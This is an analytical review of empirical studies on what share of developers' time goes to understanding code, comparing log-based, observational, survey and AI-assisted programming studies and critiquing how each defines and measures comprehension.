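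The researchers counted what was present in long sessions but didn't look at short sessions for comparison, so the counts don't show what made the sessions long. If nearly half of all the code at these companies lacked comments, uncommented code would turn up in nearly half of the long sessions even if it slowed nobody down. The interviews support some of the causes, since all ten interviewees said that missing comments made code harder to understand and nine said the same of meaningless names.

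### What the study leaves out about newcomers

Five of the ten interviewees also named unfamiliar business logic as a cause, meaning that developers don't know the rules of the banking or trading that the software handles. One said this was very common among people who had just joined a project. But the researchers did not assign this cause to any of the 200 sessions.

The method probably explains this better than the developers' knowledge does. Someone replaying a session can see that the code has no comments but not how much the developer knows, so a newcomer and an expert reading the same uncommented file would get the same label. The order of the work may have mattered too. According to the published paper, the researchers first collected causes from the interviews and then looked for them in the sessions. According to the draft, however, the sessions had already been sorted when unfamiliar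 business logic came up in the interviews, so nobody would have been looking for it.

The sample also contained few people who were new to their code. The researchers excluded the two new projects and dropped the participant with 96 hours "to reduce the noise". His total was high because he had just joined his team and was getting to know the project.

Dropping the 79th developer made little difference to the headline figure, which may still include him. The draft has 79 developers and 3,244 hours, exactly 96 hours more than the published total, but the same comprehension share of 57.62 percent. The participants listed for each project in the published paper still add up to 79. Even if he had spent 90 percent of his time on comprehension, he would have raised an equally weighted average by only 0.4 points.

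More importantly, the study gives no separate figure for newcomers. The draft mentions two people on project G who were new to the team and had each worked more than 80 hours. The published paper mentions only one of them, whom the researchers dropped. The other presumably stayed in the data, but that person's percentage is reported only as part of the average for 21 people.

The study's closest figure for unfamiliar code is an estimate from two senior interviewees who had led a project to rebuild old systems. The developers had little or no documentation, so they had to work out what the code did by reading it. The two interviewees estimated that comprehension took more than 90 percent of the developers' time. They were recalling one difficult kind of project, and the researchers had no recordings of it to check the estimate against.

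## Programming tasks watched and labelled by researchers

Both log studies used a fixed rule to count pauses as comprehension. Other researchers have watched screen recordings and labelled the activities themselves, or asked programmers how long they spent understanding the code. Those who labelled recordings found much less reading and much more editing than the logs suggest.

### Ten developers and a 503-line program

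In *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* (2006), Ko, Myers and colleagues gave developers 70 minutes to work on a small drawing program written in Java. The developers had three faults to fix and two features to add, and earned $10 for each success. The code had no comments or documentation, and none of them had seen it before. The researchers recruited 31 people and analysed the ten with the most Java experience. All ten were students, though seven rated themselves as Java experts.

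The researchers interrupted the developers with a multiplication problem about every three minutes to imitate colleagues asking for help. These problems took up 22 percent of the session. The researchers excluded that time from their percentages, which left about 55 minutes per person.

Two of the researchers went through the recordings together and logged 2,870 actions with start and stop times. They describe the division of time in round fractions, such as "about a fifth" for reading code. MC Press Online gives more exact percentages for what is evidently the same study. Combining the two accounts gives this breakdown:

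| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Searching and navigating | 27% |
| Reading code | 21% |
| Editing code | 20% |
| Testing the program | 12% |
| Reading documentation for Java's libraries | 6% |
| Switching between applications | 5% |
| Everything else, including reading the task instructions | 9% |

Reading code and documentation took 27 percent of the time. Adding searching and navigating raises the share to 54 percent, and adding testing raises it to 66 percent. So the study supports "half or more" only if navigation counts as comprehension. With navigation included, both log studies gave much higher figures, 73 and 82 percent.

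The researchers did not solve the problem of pauses either. *Eliciting Design Requirements for Maintenance-Oriented IDEs*, an earlier paper by Ko, Aung and Myers on the same sessions, says the researchers identified reading by the text cursor moving through code or the mouse hovering over it. But the 2006 paper adds that they generally labelled activity as reading by default when they saw no other action.

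Even with that default, reading took up only a fifth of the time, probably because the actions were long, averaging about 11 seconds. A single edit or search could include several pauses that the log studies, with their one-second threshold, would have counted as understanding.

### What the 35 percent measures

The study's best-known figure, 35 percent, comes from a separate calculation. Ko and colleagues added up the time developers spent moving between pieces of code, stepping through search results, returning to places they had left and finding their place again after switching tasks. The total was 19 minutes, or 35 percent of the time excluding interruptions. The developers spent about ten of those minutes scrolling within files to find something.

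The researchers call this the "mechanics of navigation" and thought better tools could remove some of it. Minelli and colleagues therefore cite the 35 percent correctly as navigation, while Xia and colleagues mistakenly cite it as understanding. Ko, Myers and colleagues also treat their result as navigation in *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code*. They cite the 24 percent that Xia's group found for navigation, not the 58 percent for comprehension, to show that programmers still spend a lot of time navigating.

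The 35 percent is also larger than the table's 27 percent for searching and navigating, so it must include at least eight percentage points that the researchers had labelled as something else, probably reading. Adding it to the 21 percent for reading would count some minutes twice.

Developers in the study spent an average of 25 minutes looking at code unrelated to their task. The 2006 paper reports this as about 36 percent of their time and the earlier paper as 46 percent, because they use different denominators. The earlier paper's figure excludes interruptions, while the 2006 figure is a percentage of the full 70 minutes, even though that paper says its percentages exclude interruptions.

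### Working in unfamiliar code

These participants resembled someone reviewing an AI agent's change more than most people in the log studies did, because they had never read the code and had nobody to ask about it. Ko and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to developers who know their code well, but that limitation is an advantage for estimating review time. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) also reports that professionals gather information differently depending on how familiar they are with the code, though it doesn't report how much time this adds.

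One task shows how unfamiliarity with code can slow developers down. Users had complained that they couldn't select yellow, because the program read the green slider twice and never read the blue one. Half of the developers first looked in a class called PencilPaint, but the fault was in the more vaguely named PaintWindow. The task took ten minutes on average, although the fault was a single wrong value.

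Developers also had to understand more code than they changed. The smallest solution for adding a line-thickness slider took 12 lines. The researchers estimated that developers treated an average of 33 lines as relevant, judging by what they edited, looked up or followed to other code. Developers returned to relevant code an average of 18 times during that task.

A reviewer's work would differ somewhat from the participants'. The changed lines are already marked, so a reviewer spends less time searching for the right place, but may still have to find the code those lines depend on. Unlike the participants, a reviewer usually doesn't write the changes. The 503-line program was also small enough to read in full, which is rarely possible with commercial software.

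### Thirty-four changes by graduate students

Wilson, Senin and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change*, used much larger programs: a text editor of about 100,000 lines and a reference manager of about 78,000. Seventeen graduate students with nine months to four years of programming experience each added a feature to one program and then a feature to the other. They had not seen either program's source code before. Before the second change, the researchers taught them a step-by-step method for changing software and gave them JRipples, a tool that helps find the code a change will affect.

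The researchers wanted to test the method and the tool, but they also calculated how much of the time spent on each change went to comprehension. The median was 50 percent, which they say replicates the evidence for the old figure of about half.

The students worked on their own laptops in their own time. A plug-in recorded their activities in the Eclipse editor, and they also reported how long they spent, which assistants checked against the logs and in interviews. The paper divides all the time into "comprehension" and "implementation" but gives no rule for separating the two. The students had no set method to follow for the first change, so each of them presumably decided when comprehension ended and implementation began.

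Many of the times also look like estimates. Of the 34 comprehension and implementation times for the first round of changes, 20 are whole numbers of hours, compared with only two in the second round. If the first-round times had come from the plug-in, far fewer would be whole numbers.

The median is exactly 50 percent because of three changes on which students spent equal time on comprehension and implementation: 20 minutes each, 8 hours each and 16 hours each. Without these changes, the median would be 45 percent. The researchers allowed at most 16 hours for either part, so the student who spent 16 hours on each may have split the time equally only because of the limits.

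Comprehension still took roughly half the time, but its share ranged from 19 to 97 percent across individual changes. At the low end, one student spent three hours on comprehension and thirteen on implementation. At the high end, another spent eight hours on comprehension and fifteen minutes on implementation. The middle half of the changes fell between 36 and 69 percent. Everyone was new to the code, so unfamiliarity alone can't predict the share for a particular change.

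The two rounds also show why a share is a poor guide to hours.

| | First change, unaided | Second change, with method and tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average comprehension time | 374 minutes | 127 minutes |
| Average implementation time | 280 minutes | 148 minutes |
| Comprehension as a share of all time | 57% | 46% |
| Median share per change | 50% | 43% |

Comprehension time fell by two-thirds, but its share of the total fell by only eleven percentage points because implementation became faster too. The drop in implementation time was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every student made the unaided change first.

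This study offers some independent support for the log-based figures, because its percentages don't depend on counting pauses. But it only supports a figure of about half, with wide variation, for inexperienced programmers in unfamiliar code, so it doesn't help in choosing between 58 and 70 percent.

### Professionals on live streams

Some developers broadcast their work online and explain it to viewers as they go. Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, used 15 recordings of these broadcasts, about 30 hours in total, from 11 professionals working on open-source projects. They had contributed to open-source software for 7 to 31 years and probably knew their code much better than the students in the other two studies.

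The researchers separated debugging, meaning the time from noticing a fault to fixing it or giving up, from other programming. They then labelled activities by what the developer had open or was running. They counted a whole visit to a code file as editing if the developer changed anything, and as browsing otherwise.

| Activity | Debugging | Other programming |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files | 38% | 36% |
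| Browsing files | 16% | 13% |
| Consulting outside resources | 4% | 5% |
| Everything else, mainly testing and inspecting the running program | 42% | 46% |

Browsing is the closest of these categories to reading code, but it excludes reading done during a visit that included an edit. On average, developers later edited two-thirds of the files they had browsed while debugging, so the same file could count as browsing on one visit and editing on a later one.

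Two researchers separately labelled a sample of activities and agreed closely, scoring 84 percent after correcting for chance. This shows they could apply the rules consistently, but "editing" may still have been a poor description of what the developers were doing.

The percentages also changed when the study appeared in a journal. *What constitutes debugging?* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2023) again covers 11 developers, 30 hours and 89 debugging episodes, but it reports that consulting outside resources takes up 24 percent of non-debugging work instead of 5 percent. In debugging, editing takes up 41 percent, testing 29, inspecting the program's state 16 and consulting outside resources 6. If these are all shares of the same total, only 8 percent remains for browsing and everything else, half of what browsing alone took up in the earlier version. Such large changes must come mainly from how the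 researchers labelled or added up the time, so the smaller categories deserve little weight.

In debugging episodes of less than a minute, developers made their first edit after six seconds on average and spent 88 percent of the time editing and testing. In episodes of more than about twelve minutes, they waited just over three minutes before editing and spent 54 percent of the time editing and testing. Compared with the short episodes, they spent more of the time browsing code and inspecting values in the running program.

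Developers spent an average of 6 minutes on faults they had just introduced and 51 minutes on faults from a project's list of reported problems. Knowing the code they had just written may have helped, but faults that reach a public list are probably harder to begin with.

### How the rules treat a ten-second pause

Editing took about 5 percent of the time in both log studies, 20 percent in the study by Ko and colleagues and 36 to 38 percent on the live streams. The studies differed in both the work they covered and the labels they used.

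If a developer types for four seconds, stops for ten and then types for another six in the same file, the four schemes would treat the ten-second pause differently.

| Study | Label for the ten-second pause |
|---|---|
| Minelli and colleagues; Xia and colleagues | Understanding |
| Ko and colleagues | Editing if the researchers logged one continuous edit, otherwise reading |
| Wilson and colleagues | Probably implementation, since the student was writing the change |
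| Alaboudi and LaToza | Editing |

Half of these twenty seconds count as understanding under the log studies' rule, and none do under the live-stream rule. The better label depends on whether she stopped to check what the next function does or to choose a variable name. The streamers' commentary might sometimes have shown why a developer stopped, but the researchers labelled file visits by whether the file changed, not by what the developer was trying to find out.

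Applying the log studies' rule to the live streams would bring the results much closer together. If the streamers typed for only 5 percent of their debugging time, as developers did in the log studies, up to 33 of the 38 percentage points for editing would have been reading, thinking or pausing. Adding the 16 points for browsing gives up to 49 percent of debugging time for understanding, before counting any time spent testing or inspecting the program.

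The high editing figures neither contradict nor confirm the logs, because the researchers didn't measure how much of each visit was spent typing. The streamers may also have paused more than they would have alone, since they were explaining their work to an audience.

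## What share of a whole working day the figures amount to

The percentages so far cover only time when developers were programming, or at least using a computer. A working day also includes meetings, email and conversations. The difference is easy to miss because Xia and colleagues write that developers spend about 58 percent of "their time" on comprehension, and call the hours they recorded "working hours". To convert such a figure into a share of the day, we need to know how much of the day was recorded.

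### Records of whole days and weeks

Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2017), in *The Work Life of Developers*, came closest to recording whole days. They followed 20 professionals at four companies in the United States, Canada and Switzerland for an average of 11 working days each. Their tool recorded the window in use every ten seconds, for 2,197 hours in total, and a pop-up prompted the developers about once an hour to say what they had been doing. The researchers used the answers to include meetings away from the computer, but only those the developers reported.

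The average day lasted 8.4 hours from first input to last, but developers used the mouse or keyboard for only 4.3 of those hours. Coding, which included reading and navigating code as well as writing it, took 21.0 percent of the time, or about 1.5 hours a day. Email took 14.5 percent, planned meetings 6.5 percent, informal meetings 3.4 percent and code review 1.3 percent. Two developers from the same company spent less than a minute a day on email, while the others averaged 74 minutes.

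Coding, debugging, code review and version control add up to 23.4 percent of the day. Adding the remote-desktop sessions that the researchers couldn't classify (12.0 percent), work-related browsing (11.4 percent) and reading or writing documents (6.6 percent) brings the total to 53.4 percent. Comprehension could therefore take half the day only if nearly all the time spent on these activities counted, including time spent typing.

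The study probably undercounts reading, though. The tool logged a developer as idle if she touched nothing for more than ten seconds, and the researchers left idle time out of the percentages unless she had reported a meeting or a break. So if she read a function for a minute without scrolling, most of that minute would be missing from both the coding time and the total. Under the Pharo rules, nearly all of it would have counted as understanding.

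The two studies also treat longer pauses differently. About 2.5 times an hour, Meyer's developers stopped using their computers for between two and fifteen minutes. These breaks averaged 4.2 minutes and took up 10.5 minutes of every hour. Meyer and colleagues assume that most were interruptions, such as a coworker's question or a coffee break, but say developers may have spent some of them thinking about code. Under the Pharo rules, any of these breaks shorter than five minutes would have counted as understanding.

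Astromskis, Bavota and colleagues (2017), in *Patterns of developers behaviour*, logged the activity of six professional developers, two of them part-time, at a company that makes software for controlling industrial machines. They recorded 1,008 hours over six months, or about 1.3 hours per developer per working day. Holidays and business trips explain some of the gap between this figure and a full working day. The researchers also started a new session whenever more than 14 minutes passed without an event, which excluded long meetings.

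In an average session, the developers spent 61 percent of the time in code files and 14 percent emailing or messaging other developers. Utilities such as image-processing tools took 16 percent, running the program took 8 percent and looking for help online took 2 percent. The researchers couldn't separate reading code from writing it, and had no categories for meetings or code review.

These are averages across sessions, so a session of one minute counts as much as one of nine hours. The paper also gives the number and average length of each kind of activity, which is enough to calculate shares of the total time instead. By this measure, code takes 66 percent, communication 12 percent, utilities 12 percent, running the program 9 percent and online help 0.2 percent.

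*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, is the largest recent source on whole working weeks. In June and July 2024, the researchers invited 6,000 developers in India and the United States, and 484 (8 percent) completed the survey. Respondents estimated how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the last five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12 percent of the week, coding 11 percent, debugging 9 percent, designing systems 6 percent and code review 5 percent.

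*The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) gives somewhat higher figures, evidently from the same survey: 14 percent for coding, 13 for meetings, 11 for debugging, 9 for design and 6 for review. These are averages, while the lower figures accompany a box plot and are probably medians. Choudhuri and colleagues present the averages as how developers spend their week "today", but if the survey is the same, the answers are from mid-2024.

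| | Meyer and colleagues | Astromskis and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Log and hourly questions | Log | Survey |
| Coding | 21.0%, including reading | 61%, including reading | 11% (average 14%) |
| Meetings | 9.9% | Not recorded | 12% (average 13%), including other communication |
| Email | 14.5% | 14%, with other developers only, including chat | Not separate |
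| Code review | 1.3% | Not separate | 5% (average 6%) |

The sixteen activities in the Microsoft survey don't include understanding code, so a developer who spent a morning working out how a program behaves had to record that time under coding, debugging or whatever else the work was for. On average, coding, debugging and review together make up 31 percent of the week. Some of the time recorded under other categories, such as customer support, testing and security work, must also have gone to understanding code. One respondent complained that "a lot of time is lost" trying to understand how the parts of the code base fit together.

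Kumar and colleagues warn that self-reports can be inaccurate and that a security push at Microsoft may have changed how developers spent the week. The choice of categories affects the figures at least as much. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that writing code took 29 percent of a regular week, twice the Microsoft average. They put meetings at 17 percent, debugging at 14 and running tests at 10. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey in which coding took more than 60 percent of working time, because the survey also counted activities such as debugging and refactoring (tidying up code without changing what it does) as coding.

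The same paper cites a survey by the research firm IDC that put application development at 16 percent. ITC.ua (2025) lists IDC's eight categories, which add up to 100 percent without including meetings or email. So the 16 percent can't be a share of the whole week unless developers counted their meetings under categories like code deployment. *Knowledge Activation* also treats a 16 percent figure from the software company Atlassian as independent confirmation, but Atlassian mentions it as background when discussing its own survey and may be repeating IDC's number.

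### Converting the headline figures to hours a day

The Chinese study is the easiest to convert because the researchers recorded 78 people over ten working days. The 3,148 recorded hours, divided by 780 person-days, come to about 4.0 hours per person per day. Comprehension took 57.62 percent of that, or 2.3 hours, which is 29 percent of an eight-hour day.

| | Hours a day | Share of an eight-hour day |
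|---|---|---|
| All recorded time | 4.0 | 50% |
| Comprehension and navigation | 3.3 | 41% |
| Comprehension | 2.3 | 29% |
| Comprehension inside the code editor | 0.8 | 10% |

These records put developers' computer time at 4.0 hours a day, so comprehension could take half of an eight-hour day only if they did nothing else at their computers. The 4.0 hours include breaks of up to an hour, so developers used their computers for less time than that.

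The conversion assumes that everyone worked eight hours on all ten days, with the recorder running. If they worked only eight of the ten days, the recorded time rises to 5.0 hours a day and comprehension to 2.9 hours, or 36 percent of the day. If they worked ten-hour days, comprehension falls to 23 percent. The calculation also applies an average of individual percentages to the pooled hours, so it would be slightly off if people with more recorded hours spent a higher or lower share of them on comprehension.

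Xia and colleagues dropped four people for recording less than five hours, which slightly raised the average. Two of them were project managers who had many meetings that fortnight. Including all four would have lowered the average to about 3.9 recorded hours a day.

The assumption that developers did no comprehension in the four unrecorded hours matters more. It can't be quite right, since asking a colleague how a module works also counts as comprehension. For comprehension to take up half the day, developers would have needed to spend another 1.7 hours on it, or 42 percent of the unrecorded time. That seems like a lot, because the unrecorded time also included lunch, long meetings and other work away from the computer, but the study's data don't exclude it.

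Meyer's results make the four hours more believable. His participants were active at their computers for 4.3 hours out of 8.4, so two very different groups of developers both spent about half the day at the computer. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time on code. The Chinese developers spent 0.8 hours a day on comprehension in the editor, 0.2 hours on editing and 1.0 hour on navigation in all applications. Their total for code was therefore between 0.8 and 2.0 hours, depending on how much of the editing and navigation involved code, compared with 1.5 hours in Meyer's study. The agreement is rough because the two tools treated pauses differently.

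The Pharo study is harder to convert because its participants started and stopped the recorder themselves, so the 197 hours don't show how long they programmed on a normal day. An outside estimate of editor time can stand in for this. *Evolving with AI* (2026) cites a study of Visual Studio users who interacted with their editor for only 25 percent of their time. If that means two hours of an eight-hour day, 70 percent of it is 1.4 hours spent understanding code, or 18 percent of the day.

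This combines two groups who used different editors, so it is only an illustration, but it shows how much smaller the 70 percent becomes as a share of a full day. It converts to fewer hours than the Chinese study's 58 percent, which also counts reading in browsers and documents. *Evolving with AI* describes the 70 percent as including navigation, but Minelli and colleagues counted navigation separately.

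### Comparing the studies

In this table, a dash means that the researchers didn't measure the activity separately.

| Study | People | Recorded | Percentage of what | Rule for understanding | Share | With navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minelli and colleagues (2015) | 18, of whom 7 professionals | 197 hours | Time in the Pharo editor | Pauses, mouse drifting and inspection | 70% | 73% |
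| Xia and colleagues | 78 professionals | 3,148 hours | Time at the computer, including gaps of up to an hour | Pauses, scrolling and certain windows, in any main application | 58% | 82% |
| Bouraffa and colleagues | 20, of whom 13 professionals | Three tasks each | Task time | Pauses between different kinds of activity | 54% | 84% |
| Ko and colleagues | 10 students | About 9 hours | Task time without interruptions | Reading code and documentation, labelled by researchers | 27% | 54% |
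| Wilson and colleagues | 17 graduate students | About 260 hours | Time on an assigned change | No stated rule | 50% unaided, 43% with a tool | Probably included |
| Alaboudi and LaToza (2021) | 11 professionals | 30 hours | Time on live streams | Visits to code files without a change | 13–16% | – |
| Meyer and colleagues | 20 professionals | 2,197 hours | Time assigned to an activity, including reported meetings | None | – | 21%, including editing |
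| Astromskis and colleagues | 6 professionals | 1,008 hours | Computer sessions without gaps of more than 14 minutes | None | – | 61%, including editing |
| Kumar and colleagues | 484 professionals | One week, from memory | All reported working hours | None | – | – |

The rule for what counts as understanding affects the figures most. The Pharo study's 70 percent would shrink to about 4 percent if pauses weren't counted. Ko's figure doubles from 27 to 54 percent when navigation is added, for the same people and total. The live-stream figure for debugging could rise from 16 to 49 percent under the log studies' rule. So the low figures in the table don't show that those developers read less code.

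Different denominators may explain most of the gap between 70 and 58 percent, because the Chinese total includes longer breaks, which the Pharo total leaves out. They explain all of the drop from 58 to 29 percent, since both percentages describe the same 2.3 hours.

The share for code is 61 percent in Astromskis and colleagues and 21 percent in Meyer and colleagues, partly because the two groups timed activities differently and divided by different totals. Astromskis's group timed each activity until the next event, so if a developer opened a file and then talked to a colleague for ten minutes, the conversation counted as work on code. Meyer's group would have counted it as a meeting if the developer reported it, and otherwise left it out. Their total also included planned meetings, which lower the share for everything else. The choice of developers may also matter, since Astromskis's group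 recorded only six, on three small projects, but the studies differ in too many ways to say how much.

Differences between people are clearest within a single study, where everyone's time is measured by the same rule and with the same denominator. The most and least experienced developers in the study in China were 22 percentage points apart, and two of the Pharo programmers were 53 points apart. Both gaps are wider than the difference between the two headline figures.

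### Whether developers spend half of their working time understanding code

The evidence doesn't support this claim if "working time" means the working day. The claimed share comes from dividing time spent understanding code by a smaller total, usually time in an editor or at a computer. The best data come from 78 professionals in China, and the same records work out to about 30 percent of an eight-hour day, including time spent reading web pages, requirements and project documents.

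The estimate of 30 percent of the day could be too low because conversations about code went unrecorded, or too high because of the way the tool counted pauses. If developers spent 30 percent of the measured comprehension time planning new code or daydreaming, the 2.3 hours would shrink to 1.6, or 20 percent of the day. Counting all navigation as comprehension would instead raise the share to 41 percent. A range of 20 to 40 percent therefore seems reasonable for these developers.

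The narrower claim that developers spend about half or more of their recorded computer time on comprehension is better supported, if pauses count. That share is still too high for reading existing code in particular, since comprehension in the editor took 20 percent of the recorded time in China. This is about 50 minutes a day, plus any time spent searching and clicking to find the code.

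## How the time is divided when an AI tool writes the code

None of the comprehension percentages given so far come from developers who had an AI tool writing code for them. Developers with such a tool type less, and they also do things the older studies had no category for, such as writing prompts, waiting for the tool and checking its output. Recordings from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they spend a smaller share of their time reading existing code. It is less clear whether they need to understand less of it or are only postponing the work of understanding it.

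Researchers began labelling how programmers spend their time with AI tools when the tools mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Mozannar and colleagues, for example, had programmers label their own sessions with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Current agents search a project, edit many files and run the tests themselves, so those early sessions are mainly of historical interest.

### Experienced maintainers with and without AI

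The most careful comparison comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 developers working on their own open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow AI (136 tasks) or forbid it (110 tasks). The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

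Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20 percent.

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, or 29 percent of the hours worked. They then dropped recordings that were broken, showed cheating or didn't match the time the developer had reported. That left 84 hours, covering 44 tasks with AI and 30 without.

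On the tasks with AI, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the tool's output and about 4 percent waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with the tasks without AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code, a smaller share reading and searching for information, and a somewhat larger share idle.

Reading a function that Cursor had just written counted as reviewing AI output, not as reading code, so the smaller share for reading doesn't show that these developers understood less. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code they used. They also read some code they never used, since they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the tool's suggestions.

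The labels can't be compared directly with the log studies either. Labellers were told to treat a stretch as writing if the developer was editing for more than half of it, and to label reading separately only if it lasted more than about thirty seconds. So a twenty-second look at another function between two edits would usually have counted as writing, whereas the log studies would have counted most of it as understanding. The instructions also listed the label for "thinking" under miscellaneous activities, next to things like watching videos. If the researchers kept that grouping in their results, some of the idle time was probably spent understanding code.

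The recordings weren't a random sample of the work. The researchers labelled shorter recordings first, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review.

The biggest limitation for estimating review time is that the participants knew their code well. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. When Cursor put an edit in the wrong place, they could often see it at once. Someone new to the project would first have to find out where the edit belonged, so the 9 percent is probably too low for newcomers.

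AI slowed developers more on the kinds of tasks they knew best, though the researchers call the evidence for this only moderate. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps, such as when a change is saved to the project's history) estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. The researchers say their results are consistent with large time savings in unfamiliar code.

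### METR's results since the 2025 trial

The slowdown may not apply to current tools, because most of the tasks date from February and March 2025. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
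| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates point towards AI saving time, although both are also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

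An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Those are the kinds of tasks developers were holding back.

METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR is sceptical of such large estimates, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. The survey answers deserve little weight, because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether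 AI had saved them time.

Timing was also a problem in the second trial, because some participants worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running and then found it hard to say how long either task had taken. Such overlap complicates any attempt to divide up a developer's time. If a developer spends twenty minutes reading one program while an agent changes another, those minutes are comprehension time for the first task and waiting time for the second. METR's update reports task times but doesn't break them down by activity. The 2025 recordings therefore remain METR's only published breakdown, and they cover tools that developers have since replaced.

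### Faster changes without better understanding

METR measured how long the work took but didn't test what the developers understood afterwards. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Faster but Not Wiser*. They gave 15 graduate students about 3,800 lines of code from a sports data web application and asked them to add two similar features. None of them had worked on the code before. They added the first feature without Copilot and the second with it, with up to 30 minutes for each. Each feature had three steps and came with 13 automated tests.

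After each feature, the students answered eight questions, worth 15 points in total, about what the existing functions did, which files a change would affect, where to look for a fault and what removing a block of code would do. The test therefore measured their understanding of the existing application as well as the lines they had added.

| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the first step | 21.4 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
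| Average tests passed, of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Average comprehension score, of 15 | 7.86 | 7.27 |

Copilot roughly halved the time for the first step, but comprehension scores hardly changed. Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. Ten of the 15 said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application.

The time saving is probably somewhat exaggerated, because everyone used Copilot second, when they were already familiar with the application. As the researchers point out, this order should also have raised the second comprehension score, so the lack of improvement is more striking. But the students may have been tired by then, and 15 people are too few to detect a small change. Individual scores varied so much (the standard deviations were about three points) that Copilot could have raised or lowered understanding by a point without the test detecting it. The result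 is therefore good evidence that Copilot didn't greatly improve understanding, but weak evidence that it had no effect.

Even so, the students' speed was not a reliable guide to their understanding. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand usually has to work out how it behaves, so a working change is some evidence that she understood it. With Copilot, though, the students who passed more tests didn't score reliably higher on comprehension. One passed all 13 tests, scored five points on comprehension, and described the work as copying and pasting Copilot's first solution. Another passed nine tests but got none of the four points for predicting what would happen if code were removed.

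In a session of up to half an hour, students learned on average about as much with Copilot as without it, but they produced a much larger part of the feature, so they understood less for each test they passed. If the same thing happens at work, a developer who finishes twice as many changes in a week won't understand twice as much code.

The researchers also divided the students into two groups by their comprehension scores with Copilot and compared how they had spent their time.

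| During the Copilot task | Eight higher scorers | Seven lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, including accepting suggestions | 20.6% of time | 10.7% of time |
| Viewing Copilot's responses | 8.2% of time | 24.0% of time |
| Switches from writing code to viewing code | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The lower scorers spent nearly three times as much of their time looking at Copilot's responses. A log study would probably count that time as comprehension, so it could record more comprehension time for the students who understood less. The higher scorers kept going back to the code after changing it. This may have helped them understand it, or stronger programmers may check their work more often. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

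### Developers directing agents in 2026

The students used an assistant and often pasted in its code themselves. By 2026, developers could describe a change and leave an agent to carry it out. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) recorded ten experienced developers in March 2026 as they directed Copilot as an agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developers had up to two hours and 15 minutes to add a series of screens to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, with 136 tests to pass.

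Afterwards, the developers explained their process and how their solution worked. The researchers scored the explanations for the first two tasks out of 14 and split the group at the median for both test results and explanation scores.

| Tests passed / understanding | People | Average tests passed | Average understanding score | Watching the agent | Viewing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% | 1.5% |
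| High / low | 1 | 112 | 0 | 11.7% | Rarely |
| Low / high | 1 | 31 | 10 | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| Low / low | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% | 7.7% |

On average, the ten people spent about 19 percent of their time watching the agent and about 4 percent viewing code. Every group spent between 11 and 18 percent writing prompts. One person accounted for much of the 7.7 percent in the last row, so most of the ten hardly opened the code. In the study by Ko and colleagues, developers without AI spent 21 percent of their time reading an unfamiliar program that was less than a hundredth of the size.

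Developers also saw some code when reading Copilot's responses, which could include a preview of its edits, and when reviewing its changes before accepting them. The researchers put these activities in separate categories. They warn that a developer may read without touching anything or leave a window open while looking elsewhere. So the 4 percent is a reasonable measure of how little time developers spent looking through the code themselves, but not of all the time they spent trying to understand it.

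The developer who passed 112 tests and scored zero told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This is the clearest case of someone completing work in unfamiliar code without understanding it, though it involves only one person.

The high scores are harder to interpret. For each task, developers could earn up to three points for explaining the process and up to four for explaining the solution. A developer could reach the "high understanding" group with full marks for the process and half marks for the solution, and explanations that contained an important error or left out the central mechanism still received half marks. Developers who watched the agent more tended to score higher, but they may have become better at recounting what it did rather than at explaining the code.

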